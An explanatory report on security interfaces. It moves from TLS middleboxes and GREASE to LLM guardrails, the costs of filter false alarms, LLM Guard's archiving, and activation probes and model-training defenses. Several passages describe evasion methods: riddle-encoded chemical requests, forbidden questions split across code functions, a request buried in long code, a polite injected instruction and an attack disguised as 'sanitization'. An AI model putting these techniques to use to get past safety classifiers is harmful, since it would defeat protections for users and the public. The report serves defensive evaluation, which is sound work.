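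The same installed base constrained Kehrer and Gaynor. In January 2026 they announced that they would no longer wait for OpenSSL before adding features. According to pyca/cryptography's *Changelog*, on April 24 they released functions for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, but the functions worked only with AWS-LC and BoringSSL. The project's ready-made packages contained OpenSSL, so most users couldn't use them. Another release added OpenSSL support ten days later, and the packages from June still contained OpenSSL.

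### Equipment that blocked a new version of TLS

Network devices called middleboxes also depend on the details of TLS. Many companies and schools use them to inspect passing traffic. Some middleboxes blocked any handshake that didn't look like the ones their makers had tested. This delayed TLS 1.3, which was faster and more secure than version 1.2 from 2008.

Under the TLS rule for introducing new versions, the client sends the newest version it supports, and an older server is supposed to reply with the newest version it supports. But new versions were rare, so few people noticed that many servers dropped the connection when they didn't recognize the number. TLS 1.3 therefore stopped relying on the old version field. That field now always contains the number for TLS 1.2, and the client lists the versions it really supports in an extension, an optional field that older servers ignore.

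That wasn't enough to make TLS 1.3 work with every middlebox. When Google turned on the protocol in Chrome in early 2017, Chromebooks in a Maryland school district lost their connections because a proxy there couldn't handle it. Google had to turn the protocol off again.

The solution was to make the new handshake look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session, which middleboxes let through. To resume an earlier session in TLS 1.2, a client sends that session's ID, the server repeats it, and each side sends a short message before it starts encrypting. A TLS 1.3 client sends a made-up ID, the server repeats it, and both sides send the short message, although it no longer has any function. In browser trials, this change reduced failures to roughly the level of TLS 1.2, and the final standard of August 2018 includes it. Browsers still send the made-up ID and the short message, even though many of the faulty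 devices are long gone.

David Benjamin of Google designed GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility) to prevent the next such problem. The standard reserves 16 values, such as 0x0A0A and 0x1A1A, that will never mean anything. Chrome picks some at random and adds them to its lists of versions, encryption methods and extensions. A correct server ignores them, as it should any value it doesn't know. A faulty server fails to connect with Chrome, which is so widely used that the server's maker finds the mistake before selling many copies. Designers of AI protocols could reserve values in the same way.

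GREASE protects only the parts of the protocol that it exercises. In 2024, Chrome began sending post-quantum keys, which make the first handshake message too large for one packet. Some servers and middleboxes had always received that message in one piece and failed when it came in two. The random values that GREASE adds to the lists had not revealed this flaw.

### What inspection did to security

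Some middleboxes also decrypt the traffic. The company installs an extra trusted certificate authority on its employees' computers. When an employee opens a website, the middlebox connects to the site itself, creates a certificate in the site's name and presents it to the browser. This creates two encrypted connections, and the middlebox can read everything that passes between them. Some antivirus products do the same on the user's own computer. The security of the connection to the site then depends on the TLS library the middlebox's maker chose, however good the browser's own TLS code is.

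In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric and a different group of colleagues measured how common this was. Each browser has a recognizable style of handshake, so a server can detect interception when a connection claims to come from Firefox but its handshake doesn't match. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion handshakes at three places:

| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Share of intercepted connections that became less secure |
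|---|---|---|
| Firefox's update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 54% |

Many of the products accepted outdated encryption that browsers had abandoned, and some didn't check certificates properly. The figures are almost ten years old, and better products may have replaced the worst ones. An AI gateway that reads encrypted prompts has the same basic problem, because it has to end one secure connection and start another, and a mistake in its code exposes everything that passes through.

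### New code behind old functions

Replacing the code behind an interface can be easy when the interface stays the same. HACL* is a library of basic cryptographic algorithms written in F*, a language made for proving code correct. A computer checks mathematical proofs that the code always computes the right answer, never reads memory it shouldn't, and doesn't leak secrets through its timing. A compiler then translates the code into ordinary C, which most other software can use.

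Firefox adopted HACL*'s code for a common method of key exchange in November 2017, and the new code was about 20% faster than the old. Linux added code from HACL* in 2020, along with the WireGuard networking software. In 2022, a researcher found a dangerous memory bug in Python's code for the SHA-3 hash function. Jonathan Protzenko, one of HACL*'s developers, then proposed replacing all of Python's built-in hash functions with verified versions. The work took about two and a half years, ending in 2025. Python programmers didn't have to change their programs, and most probably never noticed. Many Python installations still use OpenSSL for common hashes, with the verified code as a fallback.

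Programs did not have to change to use HACL*, because a hash function takes in bytes and returns a short string no matter who wrote it. QUIC, however, needed keys that the old interface did not expose. A better prompt classifier is closer to HACL*, while a defense that reads a model's activations is closer to QUIC. But a company that switches classifiers has to test its application again, because two classifiers will disagree about some prompts, whereas two correct implementations of the same hash function always return the same output.

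Replacing a whole TLS library in this way is much harder. Rustls is a TLS library written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors like Heartbleed. Its developers have written a compatibility layer that provides OpenSSL's functions but runs rustls underneath. They aimed first at NGINX, which can use the layer without changes to its own code. But OpenSSL has thousands of functions, and different programs rely on different ones, including their odd behavior in rare cases. HAProxy tried the layer and found it too incomplete to work correctly. Using rustls directly would have required the same extensive rewriting that had kept HAProxy from using GnuTLS.

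## Text filters for language models: how they work, spread and get abandoned

Most early guardrails for language models have a simple interface. They take in text and allow it, block it or return a rewritten version. Because they need only text, they work with almost any model, including closed ones that a company can only rent.

LLM Guard, a free Python library first released in 2023, is typical. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, counts 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for replies, and gives the example of a user who types a name and a credit card number. One scanner replaces both with placeholders and keeps the real values in a store called a vault. Another scores the text for abusive language, and a third runs a classifier trained on prompt injections. If every scanner passes the text, the model answers using the placeholders, and an output scanner can put the real values back.

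According to VIPS's *LLM Guard*, the library gives the application a score, a risk flag and a cleaned string. The library doesn't block anything itself. Cankurt's sample code includes two lines that raise an error when a scanner fails, and a developer who forgets them gets no protection from the injection scanner. Developers can similarly forget OpenSSL's optional name check.

### The same kind of check in different places

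Guardrails AI, another Python library, wraps the model in a "Guard". According to TrueFoundry, a gateway company, a Guard contains one or more validators from a public hub, which can detect personal data or profanity, for example. When text fails a check, the developer can have the library raise an error, repair the text, remove the offending part or ask the model to try again.

NVIDIA describes NeMo Guardrails as a toolkit for adding programmable guardrails to conversational applications. It can check the user's message, any documents the application retrieves, the inputs and outputs of tools, and the final reply. Checking retrieved documents separately is useful because, at that point, the program can still identify them as coming from outside. The toolkit can also steer the conversation. If a bank doesn't want its chatbot to discuss politics, a developer writes a few sample questions about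 politics and a short script for the chatbot's response. When a user's message resembles the samples, a language model identifies the user's intent, and the toolkit follows the script to a prepared refusal.

Meta's Llama Guard (no relation to LLM Guard) is a language model trained to classify conversations. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by codes for the kinds of harm it found. Someone has to host it and write the code that acts on its output. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, packages several checks for agents. One detects prompt injections, one looks for security holes in code that the agent writes, and one uses a language model to check whether the agent's reasoning and actions still match what the user asked for. LlamaFirewall can then allow what it checked, block it or refer it to a person.

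Popular agent frameworks include their own checks. In OpenAI's agent kit, a guardrail is a function that returns a result and can trigger a "tripwire", which stops the run with an error. LangChain's ready-made check for personal data runs at the framework's ordinary hooks and can redact, mask or hash the data, or block the request.

Gateways such as Portkey and LiteLLM put the checks on the network path and let customers choose whose checks to use. LiteLLM has instructions for connecting guardrails from Aim Security, Airia, Akto, Alice and others, and a generic interface for guardrails that teams write themselves. Each company's guardrails can take nearly the same actions. For example, Airia's can allow, block or redact text, and Alice's can allow, block or replace the flagged text.

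| Tool | Where it runs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | In the application, or as a separate service | Pass or fail, a score and cleaned text |
| Guardrails AI | In the application, or as a separate service | Pass, an error, corrected text or a new attempt |
| NeMo Guardrails | Around the model call, or as a separate service | Allow, refuse, rewrite or follow a script |
| Llama Guard | On whatever server hosts it | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes |
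| LlamaFirewall | In the agent's program | Allow, block or ask a person |
| OpenAI's agent kit | In the agent's program | Pass, or an error that ends the run |
| LangChain's personal data check | At hooks in the agent's program | Redact, mask, hash or block |
| Portkey and LiteLLM | At a gateway | Allow, block, rewrite or only log |

A few of these do more than filter text, such as NeMo with its scripts and LlamaFirewall with its review of the agent's behavior. But simple text filtering is the easiest form for other products to integrate with. TrueFoundry runs Guardrails AI behind its gateway as a separate web service, and says it could swap in a different validator engine without changing the applications that use it. Traefik, another gateway maker, sells a confusingly named feature, LLM Guard, that connects to any web service for analyzing content. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company,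 connects its commercial checks to NeMo Guardrails.

A company with a new kind of defense can reach many customers at once if the defense takes text and returns a verdict. Otherwise, it has to persuade them one at a time. This is the hourglass pattern from the economics of interfaces, in which many products on either side connect through one shared format, in this case text.

*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) proposes consolidating the design into a single layer, explicitly modeled on web application firewalls, through which all of an application's traffic would pass. The layer would block, redact, redirect to a safe response or raise an alert. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues all work at NeuralTrust, which sells an AI gateway. Their design covers some things that a simple prompt filter misses, such as tool results and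 attacks spread over several messages. They say that handling these multi-message attacks is the hardest part to build, because it often takes another language model that knows the conversation's history and the application's purpose.

### When a check runs in parallel with the agent

A check adds a delay that users notice. Running the check while the model works can hide this delay. Whether running them together is safe depends on what the model can do before the check finishes.

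By default, OpenAI's agent kit starts its check on the user's input, called a guardrail, at the same moment as the agent. Suppose the check takes three seconds, and after two seconds the agent calls a tool that sends an email. When the check fails a second later, the kit cancels the run, but the email has already been sent. If the check had taken half a second, the kit would have canceled the run before the agent sent the email. So whether the guardrail works in time can depend on how busy a server is. Developers can make the agent wait for the check instead, but this slows the agent down.

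LiteLLM's parallel mode is safer because it covers a single call to the model. The gateway sends the prompt to the model and the checker at the same time, then holds the model's reply until the checker has finished. If the model asks to send an email, that request is in the held reply, so the agent can't act on it yet. Blocking a prompt therefore usually wastes only the money spent on one reply. However, tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, may already have run.

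Portkey can also run a check that only logs its result, without delaying or blocking traffic. This is a sensible way to try out a new filter, but someone who later sees the filter on a list of installed defenses may assume that it blocks attacks.

Replies have a similar problem because chatbots usually show them word by word, so a user may have read half of one before an output check flags it. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues suggest masking parts of the reply as it streams or cutting it off midway, which limits the harm but doesn't undo what the user has already seen.

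The timing of a check matters less than which text it covers. A check on the user's request would miss the poisoned email in the earlier example, however long it took. OpenAI's kit now also lets developers attach checks to individual tools, which is where the stranger's text comes in.

### How Llama Guard's labels spread

Llama Guard came out in December 2023 with six categories of harm, including violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, and suicide and self-harm. The second version had 11 and the third 14, mostly taken from a list by MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. The third version labels its categories from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for abuse of code interpreters.

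Later models have reused much of Llama Guard's design. NVIDIA built its first Aegis safety models by training Llama Guard further on its own data. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, also outputs a safety label and a list of categories, but it adds a third label, "controversial", and categories for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and politically sensitive topics. Google's ShieldGemma is less similar, since it answers yes or no to whether a text breaks a particular policy.

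This is weak evidence of path dependence. MLCommons wrote much of the list, and anyone who makes a list of harmful content will include violence and self-harm. Switching models is also easy, because a developer can translate one model's categories into another's with a short table.

A bigger limitation is that the categories were designed mainly for chatbots, where the danger is in the content of the text. An injected instruction such as "Please also send the summary to this address" is not violent, hateful or sexual, so a content classifier may well label it safe. Meta therefore has a separate classifier, Prompt Guard, for injections and jailbreaks.

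The first Prompt Guard had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* recommended a stricter filter for third-party content, because an ordinary document shouldn't contain anything that looks like a prompt. To follow this advice, an application had to keep track of which text came from outside. Version 2 dropped the injection label. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* called that label's objective "too broad to be useful", and the new model flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. This task is clearer for a classifier, but the polite request above might now pass this check too, since it doesn't mention earlier instructions.

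Newer classifiers rely less on fixed categories. A question that is fine in one product may be dangerous in another, so *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) shows Java developers how to use a classifier that judges text against a company's own policy. The classifier produces a score that the developer compares with a threshold. The labels have proved much easier to change than the place where the check runs, which is still before and after the model.

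### What a 1% false alarm rate costs

Suppose a company's assistant receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It therefore catches 95 attacks and misses five, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,094 alerts are for real attacks.

If a person spends five minutes on each alert, checking them all takes 841 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. If the filter blocks automatically, it rejects about 105 legitimate requests for every attack it stops. That may be acceptable when an attack could empty a bank account, but it's unreasonable when the worst outcome is rude text.

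A better detection rate barely helps. A filter that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Reducing the false alarms helps far more:

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

A second check can partly solve this problem. Suppose a slower language model reviews the 10,094 flagged requests, with the same error rates as the first filter. It would still flag 90 of the 95 attacks, but only about 100 of the false alarms. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they will often flag the same harmless sentences.

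False alarms are more likely on long documents. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning each one. If each segment has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of triggering at least one. Agents often read long documents, so a false-alarm rate that seems acceptable for a chatbot can make an agent unusable.

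The assumed 95% catch rate and 1% false alarm rate are roughly in line with what vendors report. In Meta's own tests, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of English attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Some tools raise far more false alarms. *AI-Infra-Guard* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a Tencent scanner flagged up to 18.67% of clean "skills", the add-ons that teach an agent a task. People scan a skill when they install it, not with every request, so they can tolerate more false alarms, but probably not that many.

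Independent results are scarcer, and the most useful study, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), is old. It tested agents on ordinary office tasks while attackers planted instructions in the data. One of the defenses was an injection classifier from Protect AI, the company that owned LLM Guard. The classifier scanned each tool's output and halted the agent if it found anything suspicious. With this defense, attacks succeeded only 8% of the time. But even when nobody was attacking it, the agent completed roughly two-fifths of its tasks instead of two-thirds, because the classifier kept stopping it over harmless text.

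The prompted language model in the email contest has the highest detection rate described so far, 99.4%, but buyers would need to know how many legitimate emails it blocks before comparing it with a cheaper filter. Such rates also don't hold up against determined attackers, who have repeatedly beaten published filters by adapting to them.

Buyers comparing filters in late 2026 still had little help in telling good products from bad ones, which can let the bad ones crowd out the good. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated on November 20, lists 17 tools and marks the lab results for all of them as "pending".

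### What download counts can show

LLM Guard's makers wanted it to become "the market's preferred open-source security" tool, according to an early profile, Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*. It did well by the usual measure, downloads. According to pepy.tech's *llm-guard*, developers and their automated systems had downloaded it just over three million times by June 2026, including 266,751 times in the previous 30 days. Its latest version was by then more than a year old.

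The 266,751 monthly downloads include automated builds, in which a server reinstalls all of a program's libraries whenever a programmer changes something. The number of people who installed the library may therefore be very different. A team whose server does this 20 times a day produces 600 downloads a month, so about 445 such teams could account for the whole count. But some large companies keep their own copy of a library, so thousands of their machines may add almost nothing to the count.

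Cloudsmith's *llm-guard* shows 59,827 weekly downloads but only three dependent projects (other published packages that need the library). That count probably understates real use, because it would not include a company's private chatbot. Protect AI's *LLM Security without compromising cost, speed, and accuracy* claimed over 2.5 million downloads in 2025, but pepy.tech's figures imply only about 2.1 million by March 2026. The company may also have counted something else, such as downloads of its classifier models.

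In the quarter before June 2026, almost 39% of LLM Guard's downloads were of older releases, even though the latest had been available for a year. Many of these downloads probably came from automated builds set to install a fixed version. Fixing the version is normal for software but worrying for a security tool, and it suggests that many teams install a filter once and rarely think about it again.

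LlamaFirewall had 6,256 downloads in one month in the spring of 2026, according to PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall*. LLM Guard had more than 40 times as many, although LlamaFirewall can also check whether an agent has departed from its task. The gap is consistent with convenience and an early start mattering more than protection. Protect AI advertised that customers could integrate LLM Guard "within minutes". But LLM Guard is almost two years older, and developers can get Meta's classifiers without installing LlamaFirewall, so the gap in actual use may be smaller. It also isn't certain that LlamaFirewall protects better, since no independent test has covered both.

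Asking a random sample of companies which filters they run and what they have set them to block would settle much of this.

### Who owns the filters now

Large companies have bought many of the firms that make guardrails. Agent Security Index lists six of its 17 tools as acquired or as having a parent company. F5 completed its purchase of CalypsoAI in September 2025. Check Point now owns Lakera, and SentinelOne owns Prompt Security. In August 2026 Anaconda, which distributes software for data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, announced in September that it was buying Guardrails AI.

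Only five of the 17 tools are open source or have an open-source edition: Guardrails AI, LLM Guard, Vigil, and two that belong to NVIDIA and Meta. Vigil has had no new code since January 2024. Independent open-source projects dominated the early discussion of guardrails, but hardly any are left. A project can survive acquisition, though. ModSecurity changed hands three times, and its rules are still in use.

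### What happened when LLM Guard stopped

LLM Guard first belonged to a startup called Laiyer AI, and Protect AI later took it over. In July 2025, according to Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian*, Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI and moved its commercial products into a platform called Prisma AIRS. LLM Guard's last release had come out in May 2025. The owner archived the project on July 9, 2026, so anyone can still copy the code but nobody can contribute to it. Agent Security Index reports that the project's README now describes it as no longer developed or maintained. According to Cankurt, the notice also covers the classifier models, so nobody will retrain the ones that detect injections.

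The archiving of LLM Guard was a small natural experiment. The most popular library of its type was suddenly a bad choice, which gave its users a reason to reconsider where they put their checks. *LLM Guard Is Archived*, by Ben, is the most detailed guide to leaving. Its advice calls for some caution because Ben works for Grepture, which sells a gateway and could gain these customers. The guide describes three ways to move off the library.

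The first option is to install another library. Cankurt recommends this too, and suggests NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI for new projects. Both run in the application and check text before and after the model, so a team could keep its design and most of its habits. But Guardrails AI found a buyer two months after LLM Guard was archived, so a team that followed this advice may face the same choice again.

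The second is to fork the project. At least one fork existed before the archiving. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes fixes for known security holes, support for newer versions of Python and a scanner for threats to agents, all within the original structure. An apparent second fork, from the security company Akto, had 125 downloads a week according to depscope.dev, compared with around 60,000 for the original. Ben argues that a fork makes sense only for companies that must control their own source code and have staff to maintain it. This seems right, since a filter needs new training data as well as bug fixes.

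The third is to move the checks to a gateway. Ben's best argument is that a gateway checks everything that passes through it, without relying on programmers to remember to call a library. This is an advantage with agents that make many calls nobody wrote by hand. Ben concedes that gateways usually lack some of LLM Guard's rarer scanners, such as the ones for bias.

Moving a filter from a library to a gateway can mean that it checks more text with less information about where that text came from. With a library, a developer can scan a stranger's email by itself before adding it to the prompt. A gateway receives the assembled request. Chat requests usually mark each message as coming from the system, the user or a tool, so the gateway can still tell some sources apart, but only if the application has kept them in separate messages.

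A shared gateway is also an attractive target, because it holds the keys to all of a company's model accounts. In the spring of 2026, attackers slipped malware into releases of LiteLLM. PyPI (2026), the site where Python programmers get their libraries, reports that the malware ran as soon as someone installed the package, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server.

Nobody appears to have published figures on what LLM Guard's users did after it was archived. The last reliable download count is from June, a month before the archiving. A count from early 2027 would show how many builds still install the old library, but not whether teams kept it on purpose or never reconfigured their servers. One sign of inertia is that the documentation of Langfuse, a tool for monitoring AI applications, still lists LLM Guard first among popular security libraries.

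Leaving the product looks fairly easy. In Ben's example, a team deletes a few lines that call the scanners and points its program at a different web address. Most of the work is setting new thresholds, deciding again what to block, and replacing the vault if the team used it. That might take days or weeks, far less work than the extensive rewriting that kept HAProxy on OpenSSL's interface. This kind of filter therefore only weakly meets the third condition for lock-in, that the difficulty of switching keeps the tool in place.

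Yet teams end up with another text filter on all three routes. Neither Cankurt nor Ben suggests a defense that reads a model's activations or records where each piece of data came from. One reason is that a team replacing a filter wants something that does the same job, and wants it soon. Another is that many of these teams rent a closed model and can't read its activations.

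## Defenses that need access to the model

Some defenses work inside the model instead of checking its text from outside. They read its internal computations as it processes text, or they retrain it to respond differently to an attack. Anthropic and Google use such defenses on their own models, but for most other companies they were still hard or impossible to install in 2026.

### How a probe works

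A language model breaks text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate how likely the text is to be harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

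p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1.5, 0.5 and −2 with a constant of −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 62%. An operator would block the text if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

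A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

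Training a probe is harder than running one, partly because the training data often has a single label for a whole exchange. An exchange that ends with instructions for a nerve agent may begin with a harmless question about solvents. If training penalized every low score in that exchange, the probe would learn to give high scores to questions about solvents. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight that grows exponentially with its total before the sigmoid. If three tokens have totals of −3, −3 and 4, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe can rate the first two as harmless with almost no penalty. They also average the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't block a reply.

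### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier that checked the prompt and another that checked the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real queries.

Attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the attacker asks in a riddle how to make "winter's breath" (hydrochloric acid) from "sun's fire" (hydrogen) and "sea's gift" (salt). The model answers in the same terms, and a classifier that receives only the reply lacks the context to decode them. Other attackers split a forbidden question among several functions in a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Such disguises also make the model perform worse. Two attacks of the second type cut Claude Opus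 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%.

Anthropic then built an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the prompt as the model generates it. The classifier needs only text, so a gateway could run it too if it held back each part of a reply until that part had been checked. But it used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers. Anthropic reduced this by putting a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, and later by using a probe for this first stage.

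In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combined score works better than either alone, probably because a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers did.

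| System | Cost of computation, compared with the two separate classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

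The probe's clear benefit was lower compute, about an eighth of what the two text classifiers used. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but the text-only systems in between already refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

The gain in security is less certain. At the rate for the two separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities instead of one, a difference that could be luck. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. That is reassuring, although experts working outside the official test had found such a method against the version with two text classifiers.

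The refusal rate comes from a month of "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. At a rate of 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 queries in a million, compared with the 9,999 false alarms from the filter in the earlier example. But it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary requests resemble requests about those. Prompt injections are harder to filter, because ordinary emails are full of instructions.

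### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cover only the prompt, not the reply. The researchers found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones.

Suppose an attacker puts a 50-token request inside a million tokens of ordinary program code. If the probe gives each token of the request a score of 5 and each token of code −2, the average is still almost exactly −2, and the prompt passes. Taking the highest score instead would catch the request, but any of the million tokens could then cause a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

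The Google team chose a compromise that averages the scores over ten tokens at a time, giving some tokens more weight than others, and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the team prompted to do the same job:

| Test | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
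| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe is roughly as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash on straightforward requests and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It does much worse on disguised requests, and its false alarm rate on ordinary prompts is too high for automatic blocking. Here too, combining the probe with a language model helped. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash, the two made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

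This work informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues give no detection or refusal rates from that deployment, and they write that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. OpenAI also uses probes, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

### A probe with a memory

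A newer probe is designed for agents, whose sessions can last for hours. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built it for Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). It reads the activations at one layer and keeps a running summary of the session, so its score for a command can depend on what the user asked for earlier. The summary helps with requests that sound routine. In one test session, a user described destroying a company's billing records as the "sanitization" step of a cleanup. The probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3, a Chinese language model that the researchers prompted to monitor the text, did not.

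The researchers set both monitors, a probe and Kimi K3, to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. With a stricter limit of 1%, the probe caught 65% and Kimi K3 caught 28%.

This comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the researchers trained it on more than a million labeled passages and gave Kimi K3 only a prompt. Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe on short, isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. With both monitors at the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe scored them continuously.

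The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe, the estimated share of attack attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never practiced against the probe, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also change the model itself. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described the "instruction hierarchy", in which a model learns to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and then text from tools and documents. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, which teach the model to ignore a lower-ranked instruction that contradicts a higher one. In the earlier email assistant example, the command in white letters would rank lowest.

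SecAlign, also from 2024, trains the model for a similar purpose using pairs of answers. Each training example contains a legitimate request, data with an instruction hidden in it, and two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the hidden instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. SecAlign requires both a retrained model and an application that puts the request and the data in separate, specially marked parts of the prompt. SecAlign reported that attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

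Circuit breakers work on activations during training, so users don't have to install anything. The developers keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its activations with those of the model in training. On harmful text, training pushes the new activations away from the original ones, and the model then tends to produce nonsense or stop. Training keeps the activations as they were on harmless text to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

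None of these methods is reliable against attackers who study the defense. In late 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tailored attacks to each of 12 published defenses, including circuit breakers and a later version of SecAlign. Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Several of the 12 were text filters, so the results don't show that filters are more reliable.

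A company that rents a closed model gets whatever training the vendor has done, often without knowing the details, but can still add its own text filter. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can retrain it or choose a version someone else has retrained. The obstacle to retraining is the cost of training and testing, rather than the lack of a software hook.

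### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing dangerous material from the training data suits open-weight models particularly well. People who download a model can delete any filter or probe that comes with it, but they can't easily add knowledge that the model never learned.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal canceled only about a sixth of the improvement.

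One likely reason is that Moonshot didn't start from scratch. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The new model would have kept whatever the base had learned about attacks. General programming skill also helps with hacking, and Moonshot did not want to remove that skill.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is still good at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on three of these networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. No open-weight model had previously reached this level in the institute's tests.

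Other people can also restore some abilities later. The newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* summarizes experiments in which researchers trained open-weight models on harmless answers from stronger, protected models. This recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful abilities.

### Who can read activations

Customers of closed models generally can't use their own probes, because the vendor returns text and not activations. Sending the activations would also take a lot of bandwidth. Beam has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. At two bytes each, a single layer's activations for a 1,000-token reply would take about 10 megabytes, compared with about four kilobytes for the text. A vendor could instead run the customer's probe on its own servers and return only the score.

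A customer could also run the conversation through an open-weight model and put a probe on that model. Alfano and colleagues similarly passed some conversations from other models through Beam when they trained their probe. But the customer would then have to pay for a second model, and a probe's main advantage is that it doesn't need one.

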